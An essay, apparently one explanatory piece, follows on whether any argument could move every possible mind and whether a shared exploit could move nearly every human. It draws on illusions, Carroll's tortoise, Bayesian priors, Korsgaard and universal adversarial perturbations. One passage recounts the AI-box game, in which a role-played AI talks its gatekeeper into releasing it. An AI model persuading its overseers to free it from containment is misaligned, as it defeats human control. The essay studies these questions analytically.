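# Arguments that would move every possible mind and exploits that could move nearly every human

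## The two claims and where they come from

The Müller-Lyer figure shows two straight lines of equal length. One has short fins at each end that fold back along the line, as on a double-headed arrow, and the other has fins that splay outward, like the feathers at the tail of an arrow. Most people see the line with the splayed fins as longer. In *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, Amir and Firestone (2025) tell readers that "anyone in the room with you will probably experience it too". Franz Carl Müller-Lyer, a German psychiatrist and sociologist, published the figure in 1889, and psychologists still disagree about why it works. The Illusions Index's entry *Müller-Lyer* lists three main theories. One is that the visual system reads the fins as depth cues and enlarges the line it takes to be farther away. The other two are that it mixes the fins themselves, or the distance between their tips, into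 its judgement of length.

A mind built differently may not experience the Müller-Lyer illusion. Fuss, Bleckmann and Schluessel (2014), in *The brain creates illusions not just for us*, trained young bamboo sharks to press their snouts against a screen under the longer of two finned lines. Six of eight sharks learned the task. The researchers then added trials in which the lines were equal and only the fins differed. In 180 of these trials, the sharks chose the line that people see as longer 93 times and the other 87 times, about what chance would produce. The sharks did respond to other illusory shapes, such as a triangle that appears among three notched discs even though its edges aren't drawn.

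The shark result is weaker than it looks. When the two lines were equal, three of the six sharks each swam mostly to one side, whichever way the fins on that side's line pointed (one went left 29 times out of 30). No shark learned to tell a 6 cm line from a 5.5 cm one, either, so the test could have missed a mild illusion. Amir and Firestone report that guppies and pigeons respond to the figure much as people do. But the general point holds without the shark result, because a program that counts the pixels along each line will find the lines equal with or without fins.

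Arguments raise the same two questions as the figure. The first claim is that for any argument, however good, there could be a mind that would hear it out and stay unmoved. The second is that some idea would move nearly every human who met it, much as the fins shift nearly everyone's judgement of length. Both can be true, just as the figure fools almost everyone in the room but not the pixel counter. Even if no argument could persuade every possible mind, some idea could still persuade nearly every human. This is easy to miss because "everybody" can mean every possible mind or every human.

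### The 2008 essay

The distinction between the two claims goes back to a passing remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence. His *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), one of a series of daily blog posts, responded to a hope he had met among people who wanted to build benevolent machines. They supposed that some moral principle is so plainly right that any sufficiently advanced AI would arrive at it unaided, so programmers could leave it out. Yudkowsky answered that a mind is entirely physical, with no separate part that recognises good arguments, and that for any system that accepts an argument, someone could specify another that rejects it. He wrote that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

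*No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, a 2013 follow-up post by another writer, reads Yudkowsky's claim as covering everything, including mathematics and science. Some readers had taken the claim to be about ethics, and the post was prompted by a report that somebody had cited the essay as a decisive refutation of moral realism, the view that some moral statements are objectively true. On the post's reading, the claim is a much weaker objection to moral realism than those readers hoped. If some possible mind would reject even a correct proof in arithmetic, then rejection by some possible mind doesn't count against an argument.

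Late in the essay, Yudkowsky concedes that "there might be argument sequences that would compel any neurologically intact human", but adds that this is "hardly the same thing from a philosophical perspective". He then returns to machines. This was right for his purpose, because a fact about human brains is no reason to expect a machine of another design to share human conclusions. But he presented the second claim only as a possibility, with nothing more than an example.

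Yudkowsky jokingly compares such a sequence to the argument he uses to make people let the AI out of the box, adding "Just kidding" in a footnote. The box comes from a role-playing game in which one player acts as an AI that is sealed in a computer and can only talk, and the other acts as a gatekeeper who intends to keep it there. In *Shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky recounts winning his first two games as the AI. The second gatekeeper knew about the first result and could not imagine anything that even a superhuman AI could say to get itself released, but still lost the game and a $20 bet. Perhaps that should make people who are confident they would resist a little less confident. The two wins are not evidence that a single argument works on anyone, because two volunteers from a small community are a tiny and unusual sample, and Yudkowsky may have said quite different things to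 each of them.

### Terms

*Mind-design space* is the set of all minds that could physically exist. It includes people, sharks and a great many machines that nobody has built. *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, which Yudkowsky posted the day before the essay on arguments, maps this space and puts all of humanity in "a tiny little dot". Even among minds that a trillion bits could specify, he counts two to the trillionth power chances for any claim about all minds to be false. The dot is tiny because humans share one brain design. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, from the same week, gives an evolutionary reason for this shared design. A complex organ needs many genes working together, and selection cannot strongly favour a gene that depends on a second gene until the second is nearly universal.

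That common design is an example of a *cognitive architecture*, the fixed machinery that turns inputs into beliefs and choices and is shared by the members of a species or by copies of a system. The architecture includes whatever in human vision makes a line with splayed fins look longer, but not a person's opinion about the lengths of the two lines. Measuring the lines with a ruler can change that opinion, but they will still look unequal.

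An *argument* is a set of statements offered as reasons for a conclusion. For example, someone might argue that two lines are equal because a ruler shows that each is five centimetres long. A *universally compelling argument* would be one that every possible mind accepts on meeting it. An *exploit* is an input that changes belief or choice through a feature of the receiver's architecture, whether or not it gives a good reason. The fins in the Müller-Lyer illusion are an exploit because they make equal lines look unequal without giving any reason to think they are. A true and well-founded warning is also an exploit if people believe it mainly because it rhymes.

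A *tailored exploit* is fitted to one person and is liable to fail on others. For example, a letter that plays on a man's guilt about his brother may get money out of him but have no effect on his neighbours. A *shared exploit* works on most members of a population because they have the same architecture. The Müller-Lyer figure, which makes equal lines look unequal, is a harmless example, and it already makes the second claim true in its weakest form, at least within some populations. It is still disputed whether a shared exploit exists for anything more important than the length of a line, such as a belief about what is worth living for or whom to obey.

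The *susceptible share* measures how widely an exploit works. It is the fraction of a stated population that a given input moves under stated conditions. *Evaluation of a brief online multi-index assessment for predicting increased psychotic-like experiences* (2025) includes a simple way to count it. Participants looked at the Müller-Lyer figure and scored 1 if they called one line longer and 0 if they called the lines the same. The average of these scores is a susceptible share, though an awkward one, because a person who remembers the figure from a textbook can still see a difference but answer "the same" and score 0.

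The share of people who fall for an illusion also depends on who takes the test and how it is set up. In *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (2025), experts and non-experts judged Müller-Lyer lines that differed in length. When the difference was large, experts were right 96 percent of the time and non-experts 87 percent. When it was small, the two groups did about equally well. The claim that most people fall for an illusion is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people and which test.

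The last term is *capture*, a lasting shift in a population's beliefs or values that also disables its means of noticing and reversing the shift. A large susceptible share is not enough to produce capture. The Müller-Lyer figure can fool everyone in a room, but anyone there can check the lines with a ruler. A town would be captured if it came to believe the lines were unequal, taught this to its children, and banned rulers as misleading.

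### What "compel" can mean

Yudkowsky's word "compel" can mean at least three things. An argument can give a conclusive reason, so that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. It can cause assent, so that the person who hears it comes to believe the conclusion. It can also cause action, with or without belief.

Giving a reason, causing belief and causing action often happen separately. A correct proof a thousand pages long gives a conclusive reason to accept its theorem but convinces very few people, because hardly anyone can follow it. The fins make a first-time viewer believe something false without giving any reason for it. Only action counts in the box game. The gatekeeper loses by letting the AI out, and might do so from curiosity or fatigue while still thinking the AI is dangerous.

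Action is also the easiest of the three to observe, but it can mislead. In *Truth is in the eye of the beholder*, Keep, Zulch and Wilkinson (2018) trained pet dogs to pick the longer or the shorter of two lines by touching a screen with their noses, then showed them the Müller-Lyer figure. The dogs chose as a person fooled by the illusion would. But control trials in which the two shapes were equally long from tip to tip, fins included, showed that the dogs had been going by the size of the whole shape, apparently without seeing the illusion. Similarly, counting the people who sign, buy or vote after hearing a message measures what they did, but doesn't show what any of them came to believe.

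In the first claim, Yudkowsky denies that any argument would cause every physical system that counts as a mind to agree, or to behave in a given way. He does not deny that some arguments are conclusive. The second claim is also about causes, since it concerns how people would react to an idea, and an idea could move nearly every human without giving them a good reason.

### Why the narrower claim matters

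The second claim matters for a proposal that its supporters call the *long reflection*. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that once humanity is safe from extinction and comparable disasters it should "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire", a passage *For A Deep Reflection* quotes in defence of the idea. *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, an attack on the proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, reproduces excerpts in which Ord asks that people be confident of the broad shape of their aims before each bold and potentially irreversible step, such as the genetic improvement of human biology. Estimates of how long this would take run from centuries to millions of years, according to the EA Forum's entry *Long reflection*. William MacAskill, a philosopher who also supports the idea, worries about what he calls value lock-in. *Prospect* reports his comparison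 with glassblowing, in which civilisation is still molten and the values it holds when it hardens could shape the future indefinitely. The point of waiting is that when one thinker goes wrong about what is valuable, others who don't share the mistake have time to find and correct it. But if a mistaken idea appealed to nearly every human brain through the same feature of its design, few people would be left to object, and extra centuries might only give it longer to spread. The proposal therefore assumes that the people doing the reflecting will not all be led astray by the same idea, or that enough of them would notice in time.

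## Why no argument moves every possible mind

Unlike the worry about a long reflection, the claim that no argument moves every possible mind doesn't depend on facts about human brains. Agreeing with something is a physical event, so Yudkowsky can argue for the claim by describing how to build a mind that disagrees.

### Building a dissenter

*No Universally Compelling Arguments* describes a machine that registers its acceptance of an argument when a transistor outputs +3 volts at time T. A second machine is nearly identical but has a tiny trapdoor under that transistor. At time T, a "little gray man" climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, which registers refusal. This breaks no law of physics, since the machine's makers put the gray man there. For this machine to accept the argument anyway, Yudkowsky writes, a little blue woman whom nobody built in would have to climb out of nowhere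 and strangle him.

The recipe works for any argument because it doesn't depend on what the argument says. It gives a different dissenter for each argument. One dissenter is enough to show that an argument doesn't move every possible mind, so no single mind has to reject every argument.

Some readers thought this was too easy. One imagined a computer copy of a person connected to a voice recogniser that restarts the copy whenever it hears a certain question. This reader would count the copy as a mind but not the recogniser, and on that view the gray man blocks the machine's answer without changing its mind. The state of a single transistor is also hardly a belief. If the machine registers refusal there but keeps planning and betting as though the conclusion were true, it has arguably accepted the conclusion. A real dissenter would have to differ in everything the conclusion affects. That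 is physically possible, but the dissent would then be part of how the machine thinks, as it is for the tortoise and the ball-counting minds described below.

Yudkowsky suspects that people find the claim shocking because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a core of good sense separate from the program that can overrule it. He answers that "the code is not given to the AI; the code is the AI". Programmers could write an AI that reviews its own code and rejects parts of it, but the reviewing would also be done by code that somebody wrote. He says that stripping every assumption from a mind to make it perfectly open-minded leaves a rock, which can't be persuaded of anything.

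### Counting minds

Yudkowsky also makes a much weaker argument, based on the number of possible minds. As mentioned earlier, a claim about all minds of up to a trillion bits has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. Yudkowsky takes this to suggest that for any argument, at least one possible mind doesn't accept it.

The same reasoning would count against many true statements. Another reader applied it to the statement that every whole number from one to a trillion is positive. That statement has a trillion chances to be false, but it is true because any number from one upwards must be positive.

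The huge number of possible minds would matter if each mind accepted or rejected an argument independently of the others. If each of 100 million minds had a 99.9999 percent chance of accepting it, the probability that all of them would accept would be about e^−100, which is effectively zero. But if accepting the argument followed from whatever makes something a mind, every mind would accept it, however many there were. Getting a probability from the number of minds therefore requires an account of how minds vary, which is what the two sides disagree about. The number is also a count of strings of bits, most of which presumably specify nothing that thinks.

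Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, makes a more careful version of the argument. It supposes a billion yes-or-no design choices, which give 2^1,000,000,000 designs. It allows that most minds may share a property, and concludes only that someone who dislikes the property can perhaps find an unusual design without it. That is about as much as counting can support, because even a very large set may contain no exceptions. Every number between one and a trillion is positive, for example. The gray man is better evidence because he supplies an actual exception, a machine that anyone can describe and that refuses to agree.

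### Carroll's tortoise

Lewis Carroll, who was a mathematician as well as the author of *Alice in Wonderland*, had described a subtler dissenter more than a century earlier. The journal *Mind* published his short dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* in 1895. The two characters discuss a step from Euclid:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
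- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z must be true if they are, and it challenges Achilles to force it by logic to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant another premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z, because getting from A, B and C to Z takes a further step that it hasn't agreed to. So Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D as well and still doesn't accept Z. Some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

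The Tortoise eventually grants every premise Achilles offers, but it lacks the habit that logicians call *modus ponens*, going from "X" and "if X, then Y" to "Y". Achilles keeps trying to supply this habit as a premise. Each premise only gives the Tortoise another sentence to believe, and believing that a conclusion follows is different from drawing it.

In *Created Already In Motion* (2008), Yudkowsky concludes from the dialogue that a mind needs a process that actually adds Y to its beliefs when it holds X and "if X, then Y". A rock has no such process, and giving it more premises can't start one. A reader objected that the process would need a second process to set it going, and then a third. Yudkowsky answered that such processes "don't say things; they do things". A stone likewise falls without needing a further rule to make it follow the law of gravity.

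A similar gap separates belief from action. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that believes that a toddler is on the train tracks and that, if so, pulling the toddler off is "fuzzle" (a made-up word that roughly stands in for "right"). The mind will do nothing unless its makers also built it to do whatever it labels fuzzle. Adding the belief that doing fuzzle things is fuzzle won't help. A mind could therefore accept every step of a moral argument and still not act on it.

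Philosophers don't agree that this is the point of Carroll's dialogue. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), introducing a collection of papers on it, report that more than 120 years of discussion have produced no accepted resolution. Many scholars doubt that Carroll had a specific purpose. Some of the papers discuss what justifies a rule of logic, which is a harder question than whether an argument could make a rock think. Yudkowsky's reading doesn't answer it. As a commenter on his post points out, even if a mind has to start somewhere, that doesn't show it started in the right place.

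### The barrel

A mind can also make every inference correctly and still reject a conclusion, because it started with different expectations. Bayes's rule specifies how a reasoner should revise a probability given new evidence, but not the *prior*, the probability the reasoner had before the evidence. Yudkowsky's example is a barrel of red and white balls from which someone has drawn 4 red and 1 white. Two minds with different priors can both obey Bayes's rule, yet one gives the next ball a 5/7 probability of being red and the other gives it 2/7.

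The arithmetic is short. Suppose the barrel is so large that drawing a few balls hardly changes the mix. A convenient way to describe a prior about the share of red balls is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. After *r* red and *w* white draws, a mind with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior gives the next ball this probability of being red:

(*a* + *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *r* + *w*)

If the mind starts by treating every possible share of red as equally likely, *a* and *b* are both 1, and the answer is (1 + 4) / (2 + 5) = 5/7. This is Laplace's rule of succession. Yudkowsky doesn't specify the other mind's prior, but Beta(2, 14) fits, since (2 + 4) / (16 + 5) = 6/21 = 2/7. A mind with this prior began by expecting about one ball in eight to be red, perhaps because earlier barrels from the same supplier were like that, and five draws aren't enough to outweigh that expectation.

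The five draws widened the gap between the two minds from 3/8 to 3/7. The table shows whether they come to agree if the draws continue and four in five are still red. It gives each mind's probability that the next ball is red, and adds two stranger minds.

| Draws so far | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(2, 14) | Learns in reverse | Never learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 red, 1 white | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
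| 40 red, 10 white | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 400 red, 100 white | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

*No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* describes both kinds of extra mind. The reverse learner thinks that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. The version in the table uses Laplace's rule with the colours swapped. After five draws it gives the same answer as the mind with the Beta(2, 14) prior, so nobody could tell from their answers which one was merely cautious. After 500 draws, the cautious mind has nearly reached the first mind's answer, while the reverse learner has not improved. If asked why it keeps using a method that fails, the reverse learner can reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!", a joke of Yudkowsky's that the post quotes, since its own rule treats past failure as a reason to expect success.

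The mind that never learns believes a monkey filled the barrel, giving each ball an independent one-in-four chance of being red. If so, the colour of one ball gives no information about the colour of another, so the mind always puts the probability that the next ball is red at 0.25, whatever has been drawn before.

Both strange minds can obey Bayes's rule. They differ from the other two by failing a condition in a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View*, cite the theorem as a guarantee that reasoners who share evidence will eventually agree, provided their priors are "absolutely continuous". Roughly, this means that neither reasoner gives zero probability to something the other thinks possible. The two Beta priors meet the condition. The believer in the monkey was certain from the start that about a quarter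 of the balls would be red in the long run. The reverse learner was certain of a half, because it expects any surplus of one colour to correct itself, so both gave zero probability to a long-run share of 80 percent.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only predictions of further evidence. Two minds can predict the same evidence and disagree about what explains it. For example, suppose a witness answers the same yes-or-no question many times and is either reliable, giving the right answer nine times in ten, or contrary, giving the wrong answer nine times in ten. One listener thinks it 80 percent likely that the witness is reliable, another thinks it 20 percent likely, and both start out thinking yes and no equally likely. The witness then says yes about nine times in ten. A reliable witness would do that if the true answer were yes, and a contrary witness would do it if the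 true answer were no. The first listener therefore ends up 80 percent confident that the answer is yes, and the second 20 percent confident. They agree about what the witness will say next, but more testimony from the same witness will never bring them closer on the true answer.

Freeborn and colleagues see this kind of split in the US Senate hearing of September 2018, where Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified. Before the hearing, 42 percent of people polled were unsure whom to believe. Days later only 22 percent were unsure, and 73 percent of Democrats believed Ford while 74 percent of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. Party loyalty alone could produce the same numbers, so the polls don't show that anyone was reasoning like a Bayesian. But people can disagree more after seeing the same evidence even if none of them reasons badly.

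### Narrowing the class of minds

Few people have thought that an argument would persuade a rock or a reverse learner. One commenter complained that the essay attacks a position nobody holds, and that the serious position is about arguments that would compel any sufficiently rational mind. The complaint is fair, and the universalist then has to say which minds count as rational.

One option is to count only minds that function, meaning that they get what they want more often than they would if they didn't want it. A mind that wants to live, knows that a glass contains poison and concludes that it should therefore drink will soon die. A functioning mind can hardly do without modus ponens or some ability to learn from experience. Arguments that need nothing more might persuade every functioning mind, at least in mathematics and perhaps in much of science. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*,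 Yudkowsky dismisses people who declare that anything that thinks differently is by definition not a mind. This proposal is better than their definition because it judges minds by whether they get what they want, not by whether they accept the argument in question.

A mind can function well in general even if no argument can change its view on one subject. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* gives the example of a young-earth creationist whom no evidence would move, however long he lived. Whether any human is like that is an empirical question, but such a mind is clearly possible, and a person with one could hold down a job and raise children. A mind may even do better by rejecting a sound argument if its neighbours punish those who accept it.

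*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, grants that pure reason can't compel a mind that starts from zero assumptions, and limits its claim to agents that arise, persist, improve themselves and compete. It argues that, among these agents, goals that favour greater intelligence have an advantage. Even if that is right, agents with other goals would lose out without being persuaded to change them.

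Followers of Immanuel Kant look for an argument that would move every *agent*, meaning every being that acts for reasons. Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), argues that an agent can't just follow its strongest impulse. It has to treat some impulses as reasons and others as temptations, which requires some idea of who it is, such as a parent or a citizen. These identities matter to it because it is the kind of being that needs reasons to act. So it must value the capacity to act for reasons in itself and, since reasons are by nature things people can share, in others too. On this view, anyone who acts is already committed to morality. Philosophers call the approach *constitutivism* because it derives norms from what constitutes action.

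Korsgaard claims that agents are committed to her conclusion whether or not they admit it, so an agent that rejects it is being inconsistent. The gray man is not a counterexample to this claim, because she doesn't predict that every agent who hears her argument will agree, just as a logician doesn't predict that everyone will follow a proof.

David Enoch's reply, *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), introduces the shmagent, a creature that behaves very much like an agent but lacks whatever aim or principle is supposed to make something an agent. If a constitutivist tells it that its behaviour doesn't count as real action, it can answer that it is happy with "shmaction". To show that it is missing something, the constitutivist needs to give it a reason to be an agent. But constitutivism can't take that reason for granted, because it was supposed to explain where such reasons come from.

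Constitutivists answer that nobody can ask for such a reason from outside, because asking for reasons and weighing them is what agents do. Enoch replies that someone who can't stop playing chess may still wonder whether there is any point in checkmating the opponent, and being unable to stop doesn't give them one. The constitutivist's answer has some force against a human sceptic, who is asking for reasons. It has less force across all possible minds, which may include machines that plan and build very capably without ever asking for reasons. Korsgaard could therefore be right about what agents are committed to, and her argument could still fail to move some minds.

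### Validity without universal assent

The same is true outside ethics. The Tortoise refuses a step in geometry, and the strange minds at the barrel refuse an ordinary scientific inference. Yudkowsky concludes that an argument's validity or a belief's justification can't depend on persuading every physically possible mind.

Logicians define an argument as valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, regardless of whether anyone accepts it. In Carroll's example, if premises A and B are true, the two sides of the triangle are equal even if the Tortoise never accepts this. Some possible mind would also reject Yudkowsky's argument that no argument persuades every possible mind, but that doesn't make his argument weaker.

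This is why the result gives no special reason to reject moral realism. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* compares morality with the age of the earth. Some possible mind would keep believing the earth is young whatever evidence geologists showed it, but nobody concludes from this that the earth has no particular age.

This helps moral realists only a little, because a critic can restate the argument for a narrower class of minds. A comment under the post does this by suggesting that any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind would eventually accept relativity and quantum mechanics, at least as approximations. But a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips might be just as sane and intelligent and still not value life or justice. The reverse learner's predictions keep failing, whereas it is hard to say what the paperclip maker gets wrong by its own standards.

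That is a more serious challenge to moral realism. It depends on the *orthogonality thesis*, the view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The gray man doesn't support that thesis, and Korsgaard would deny that an agent could care only about paperclips and be fully consistent. A realist who accepts the thesis can still use the example of the toddler on the tracks. The paperclip maker may know that saving the child is right but not be built to act on that knowledge. Its indifference wouldn't show that there was no moral fact to know.

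## Why the result does not cover a single species

None of the dissenters described so far, such as the machine with the gray man inside or the reverse learner, has to be human, so they don't show that any living person would refuse a given argument.

### The claims in symbols

Let *M* be the set of all possible minds and *H* the subset of living humans. Let R(*m*, *a*) mean that the input *a* moves the mind *m* under some fixed conditions. The input can be an argument, a picture or anything else a mind can take in. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one" and ¬ means "not".

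The first claim is that no input moves every possible mind:

¬∃*a* ∀*m* ∈ *M*: R(*m*, *a*)

This is the same as saying that every input fails on at least one mind. The second claim, in its strongest form, is that some input moves every human:

∃*a* ∀*h* ∈ *H*: R(*h*, *a*)

The first claim implies that each input has a dissenter in *M*, but not where in *M* that dissenter is. The table shows a world of five minds and two arguments in which both claims are true.

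| Mind | Human? | Does argument 1 move it? | Does argument 2 move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Machine 2 | No | Yes | No |

Each argument moves four of the five minds, including all three humans, and the one it fails to move is a machine. Adding a million more machines, each built to refuse something, would not change the human rows.

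The inference does work in the other direction. If argument 1 had failed on Ben, it would have failed on a possible mind, because Ben is one. Finding a human dissenter for every argument would therefore prove the first claim, but finding machine dissenters cannot refute the second, however many there are.

### Three claims about people

"People are exploitable" can mean at least three things, depending on the order of "every" and "some":

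- **The tailored claim:** for every person, some input moves that person (∀*h* ∃*a*: R(*h*, *a*)).
- **The everyone claim:** some single input moves every person (∃*a* ∀*h*: R(*h*, *a*)).
- **The share claim:** some single input moves at least a share *s* of people, such as 60 or 95 percent.

Suppose a swindler has three begging letters and the same three people to send them to.

| Person | Letter about a brother | Letter about a debt | Letter about a lost dog |
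|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Pays | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Ben | Ignores it | Pays | Pays |
| Chloe | Ignores it | Ignores it | Pays |

Each of the three people has a letter that works on them, so the tailored claim is true. The everyone claim is false because no single letter works on all three. The share claim is true for any share up to two thirds, because the letter about the dog works on two of the three.

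The everyone claim implies both the tailored claim and the share claim. If one input moves every person, then each person has an input that moves them, and the share is 100 percent. The tailored claim doesn't imply the everyone claim, because each person might need a different input. It also doesn't guarantee that any one input moves more than a trivial share of people, since the best one might work on just one person in eight billion. The share claim doesn't imply the tailored claim either, because an input could move 95 percent of people while nothing moved the other 5 percent.

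The tailored claim is stronger if every person can be moved by some input on a short list. If each person is moved by at least one of *k* inputs, at least one of those inputs must move 1/*k* of people or more. For example, if each person would be fooled by at least one of twenty scripts, the most effective script would fool at least 5 percent of people.

The difference affects what a persuader's record is evidence for. If a con artist studies each victim and succeeds every time, that supports the tailored claim, at least for people like those victims. An advertiser who sends the same words to a whole country tests the share claim.

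### The Tortoise's records

In *Contracrostipunctus*, a dialogue from his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter uses Carroll's two characters in a story about the tailored claim. The Tortoise's friend the Crab has bought a record player that, according to the salesman, can reproduce any sound. The Tortoise writes to the manufacturer for the design, works out which sounds would shake the machine to pieces, and brings the Crab a record called "I Cannot Be Played on Record Player 1". The player breaks after a few notes. The Crab buys a better model, so the Tortoise requests the new design and composes "I Cannot Be Played on Record Player 2".

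After a few more rounds, the Crab orders Record Player Omega, which scans each record with a camera, calculates what the sounds would do to the player and rebuilds itself if they are dangerous. Achilles assumes this ended the trick. The Tortoise hints that it didn't by asking whether Achilles knows Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

The theorem has the same order of quantifiers as the story. For every consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list, there is a true sentence about whole numbers that the system can't prove. But no single true sentence is unprovable in all such systems, because anyone can add the sentence as an axiom to a system whose axioms are true. The enlarged system proves that sentence but can't prove some other true sentence.

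In the story, likewise, every sufficiently good player has a record that breaks it, but the Tortoise has to compose a new one for each model, and nothing suggests that one record would break them all. If everyone on the Crab's street had bought Record Player 1, though, the Tortoise's first record would have broken every player there. How many machines one record can break therefore depends on how many have the same design.

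The story doesn't prove the tailored claim about people. As Achilles points out, the Crab could have escaped by buying a low-fidelity player, which couldn't produce the fatal sounds. People may escape some exploits in the same way, since a subtle argument won't move someone who can't follow it or stops listening. The Tortoise also had blueprints of the Crab's player, and nobody has blueprints of a human brain.

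### A share of what?

An input can move almost every human and still move almost none of the possible minds. The size of its reach depends on how one weights the minds, which mathematicians call the choice of *measure*. Its reach is tiny under a measure that gives every possible design the same weight, and huge under one that gives every living person the same weight and everything else none.

The share of humans that an input moves can be far larger than the share of possible minds it moves. Suppose a thousand bits were enough to specify a mind, which is far too few, so that there were 2^1000 possible designs. Eight billion people, even if no two had the same design, would account for only about 2^33 of them. An input that moved every person and no other mind would therefore move only about one design in 2^967.

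If humanity were a random sample of possible minds, the share of humans that an input moves would roughly match the share of possible minds it moves. An input that moves one design in a million would move about 8,000 of eight billion randomly drawn minds. But if all eight billion were copies of a single design, it would move either all of them or none, and the one-in-a-million figure wouldn't be enough to predict which.

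People share a brain design, which makes them much closer to exact copies of one another than to random draws from all possible minds. Yudkowsky writes in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. His example of a design that evolution has preserved is ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. Physics allows many other molecular machines, but that doesn't make the actual ones more varied.

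Image-recognition software gives a measured example of an input with this kind of reach. Researchers already knew that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels very slightly, but they calculated a separate change for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one change that would work on most pictures. In their notation, *k*(*x*) is the label that the classifier gives to picture *x*, and they wanted a small change *v* such that

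P(*k*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *k*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − δ

for pictures drawn from a distribution μ, where δ is the share of pictures on which the change may fail. Their algorithm went through a set of pictures one by one. Whenever the current *v* failed to change a picture's label, the algorithm added the smallest extra push that would do so, then trimmed *v* back to the size limit. The researchers built each change from 10,000 pictures and tested it on 50,000 others. On six classifiers, it altered between 78 and 94 percent of the labels, though a person could hardly see it.

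The "universal" in the paper's title is relative to μ, the distribution of natural images. Most possible grids of pixels look like static, and the result doesn't cover them. A persuader would likewise only need an input that works on the people who exist, not on every possible mind. But the classifier result doesn't show that such an input exists. Changing someone's values is very different from changing a picture's label, and the researchers could inspect the classifiers' inner workings in full.

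### How sharing can fail

Even within one species, an exploit may work only on people who have several traits at once. A fraudulent charity appeal might work only on people who read its language, trust the post, have money to spare and feel sorry for the supposed victims. In the simplest model, an exploit works on exactly those people who have all of *n* traits. If a share *p* of people has each trait, independently of the others, the exploit works on a share *pⁿ*.

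| Traits needed | Each in 99% of people | Each in 95% of people | Each in 90% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 73% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 4% |

If an exploit depends on ten traits, lowering the share of members who have each trait from 99 to 90 percent cuts the exploit's reach from about 90 percent of the species to about 35 percent. A species can therefore be hard to move with a single input even when each trait is very common.

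This gives some reason to expect that shared exploits are easier to find for simple effects than for important ones. An illusion of length may need little more than ordinary eyesight. A message that changes what someone lives for probably has to get past their language, religion, loyalties and memories, many of which differ from person to person.

An exploit's reach depends heavily on whether the traits it requires are independent. Suppose an exploit requires ten traits, each present in 90 percent of people. It reaches 90 percent of people if the same people have all ten, but nobody if a different tenth of the population lacks each trait. When each trait is present in 99 percent of people, the range is only 90 to 99 percent, because ten separate groups of exceptions add up to just a tenth of the population.

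A persuader can also try more than one exploit. If three exploits each reach 35 percent of people and rely on unrelated traits, about 73 percent of people will fall for at least one (1 − 0.65³). If all three lead to the same belief, most of the population may end up holding it, even though no single exploit reaches a majority.

### Does variety protect people?

Someone who finds shared exploits implausible can accept the logic so far and still argue that minds can be built in so many ways, and people differ so much in genes and experience, that many people would surely resist any given input. Rouder and Haaf (2021), in *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?*, find a similar belief among psychologists, which they call the *arbitrary behavioral diversity* hypothesis. It holds that people are so diverse that, on any task, somebody must truly respond in the opposite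 way to everyone else.

They doubt that this is true of everything. They can't conceive of anyone who startles more at a soft noise than at a loud one. Even if such people exist but are too rare to turn up in studies, a theory that fits everyone else would, in their view, be quite an achievement. Similarly, an exploit could miss a few rare people and still be a disaster for everyone else.

People differ in direction on some things, such as handedness (about 9 percent are left-handed), tastes and politics. This doesn't guarantee that they differ on others, even within a single task. Rouder and Haaf reanalysed an experiment in which 58 people judged whether striped patches tilted left or right. The evidence favoured, by about 8 to 1, the view that everyone was faster when the tilt was larger. Most people were also quicker to recognise a slight tilt to the right than one to the left, but the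 evidence favoured, by about 1,700 to 1, the view that some people truly showed the reverse.

The argument from variety therefore needs evidence about the particular weakness that an exploit uses. An average can't supply it. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, simulated 50 people, some of whom an experimental treatment pushed one way and some the other. The average effect in the simulated population was zero, yet tests on each person separately found an effect in 32 of the 50. Each test had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, so if γ is the share of people in whom the test would detect a true effect, the expected share of positive results is

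0.05 × (1 − γ) + γ

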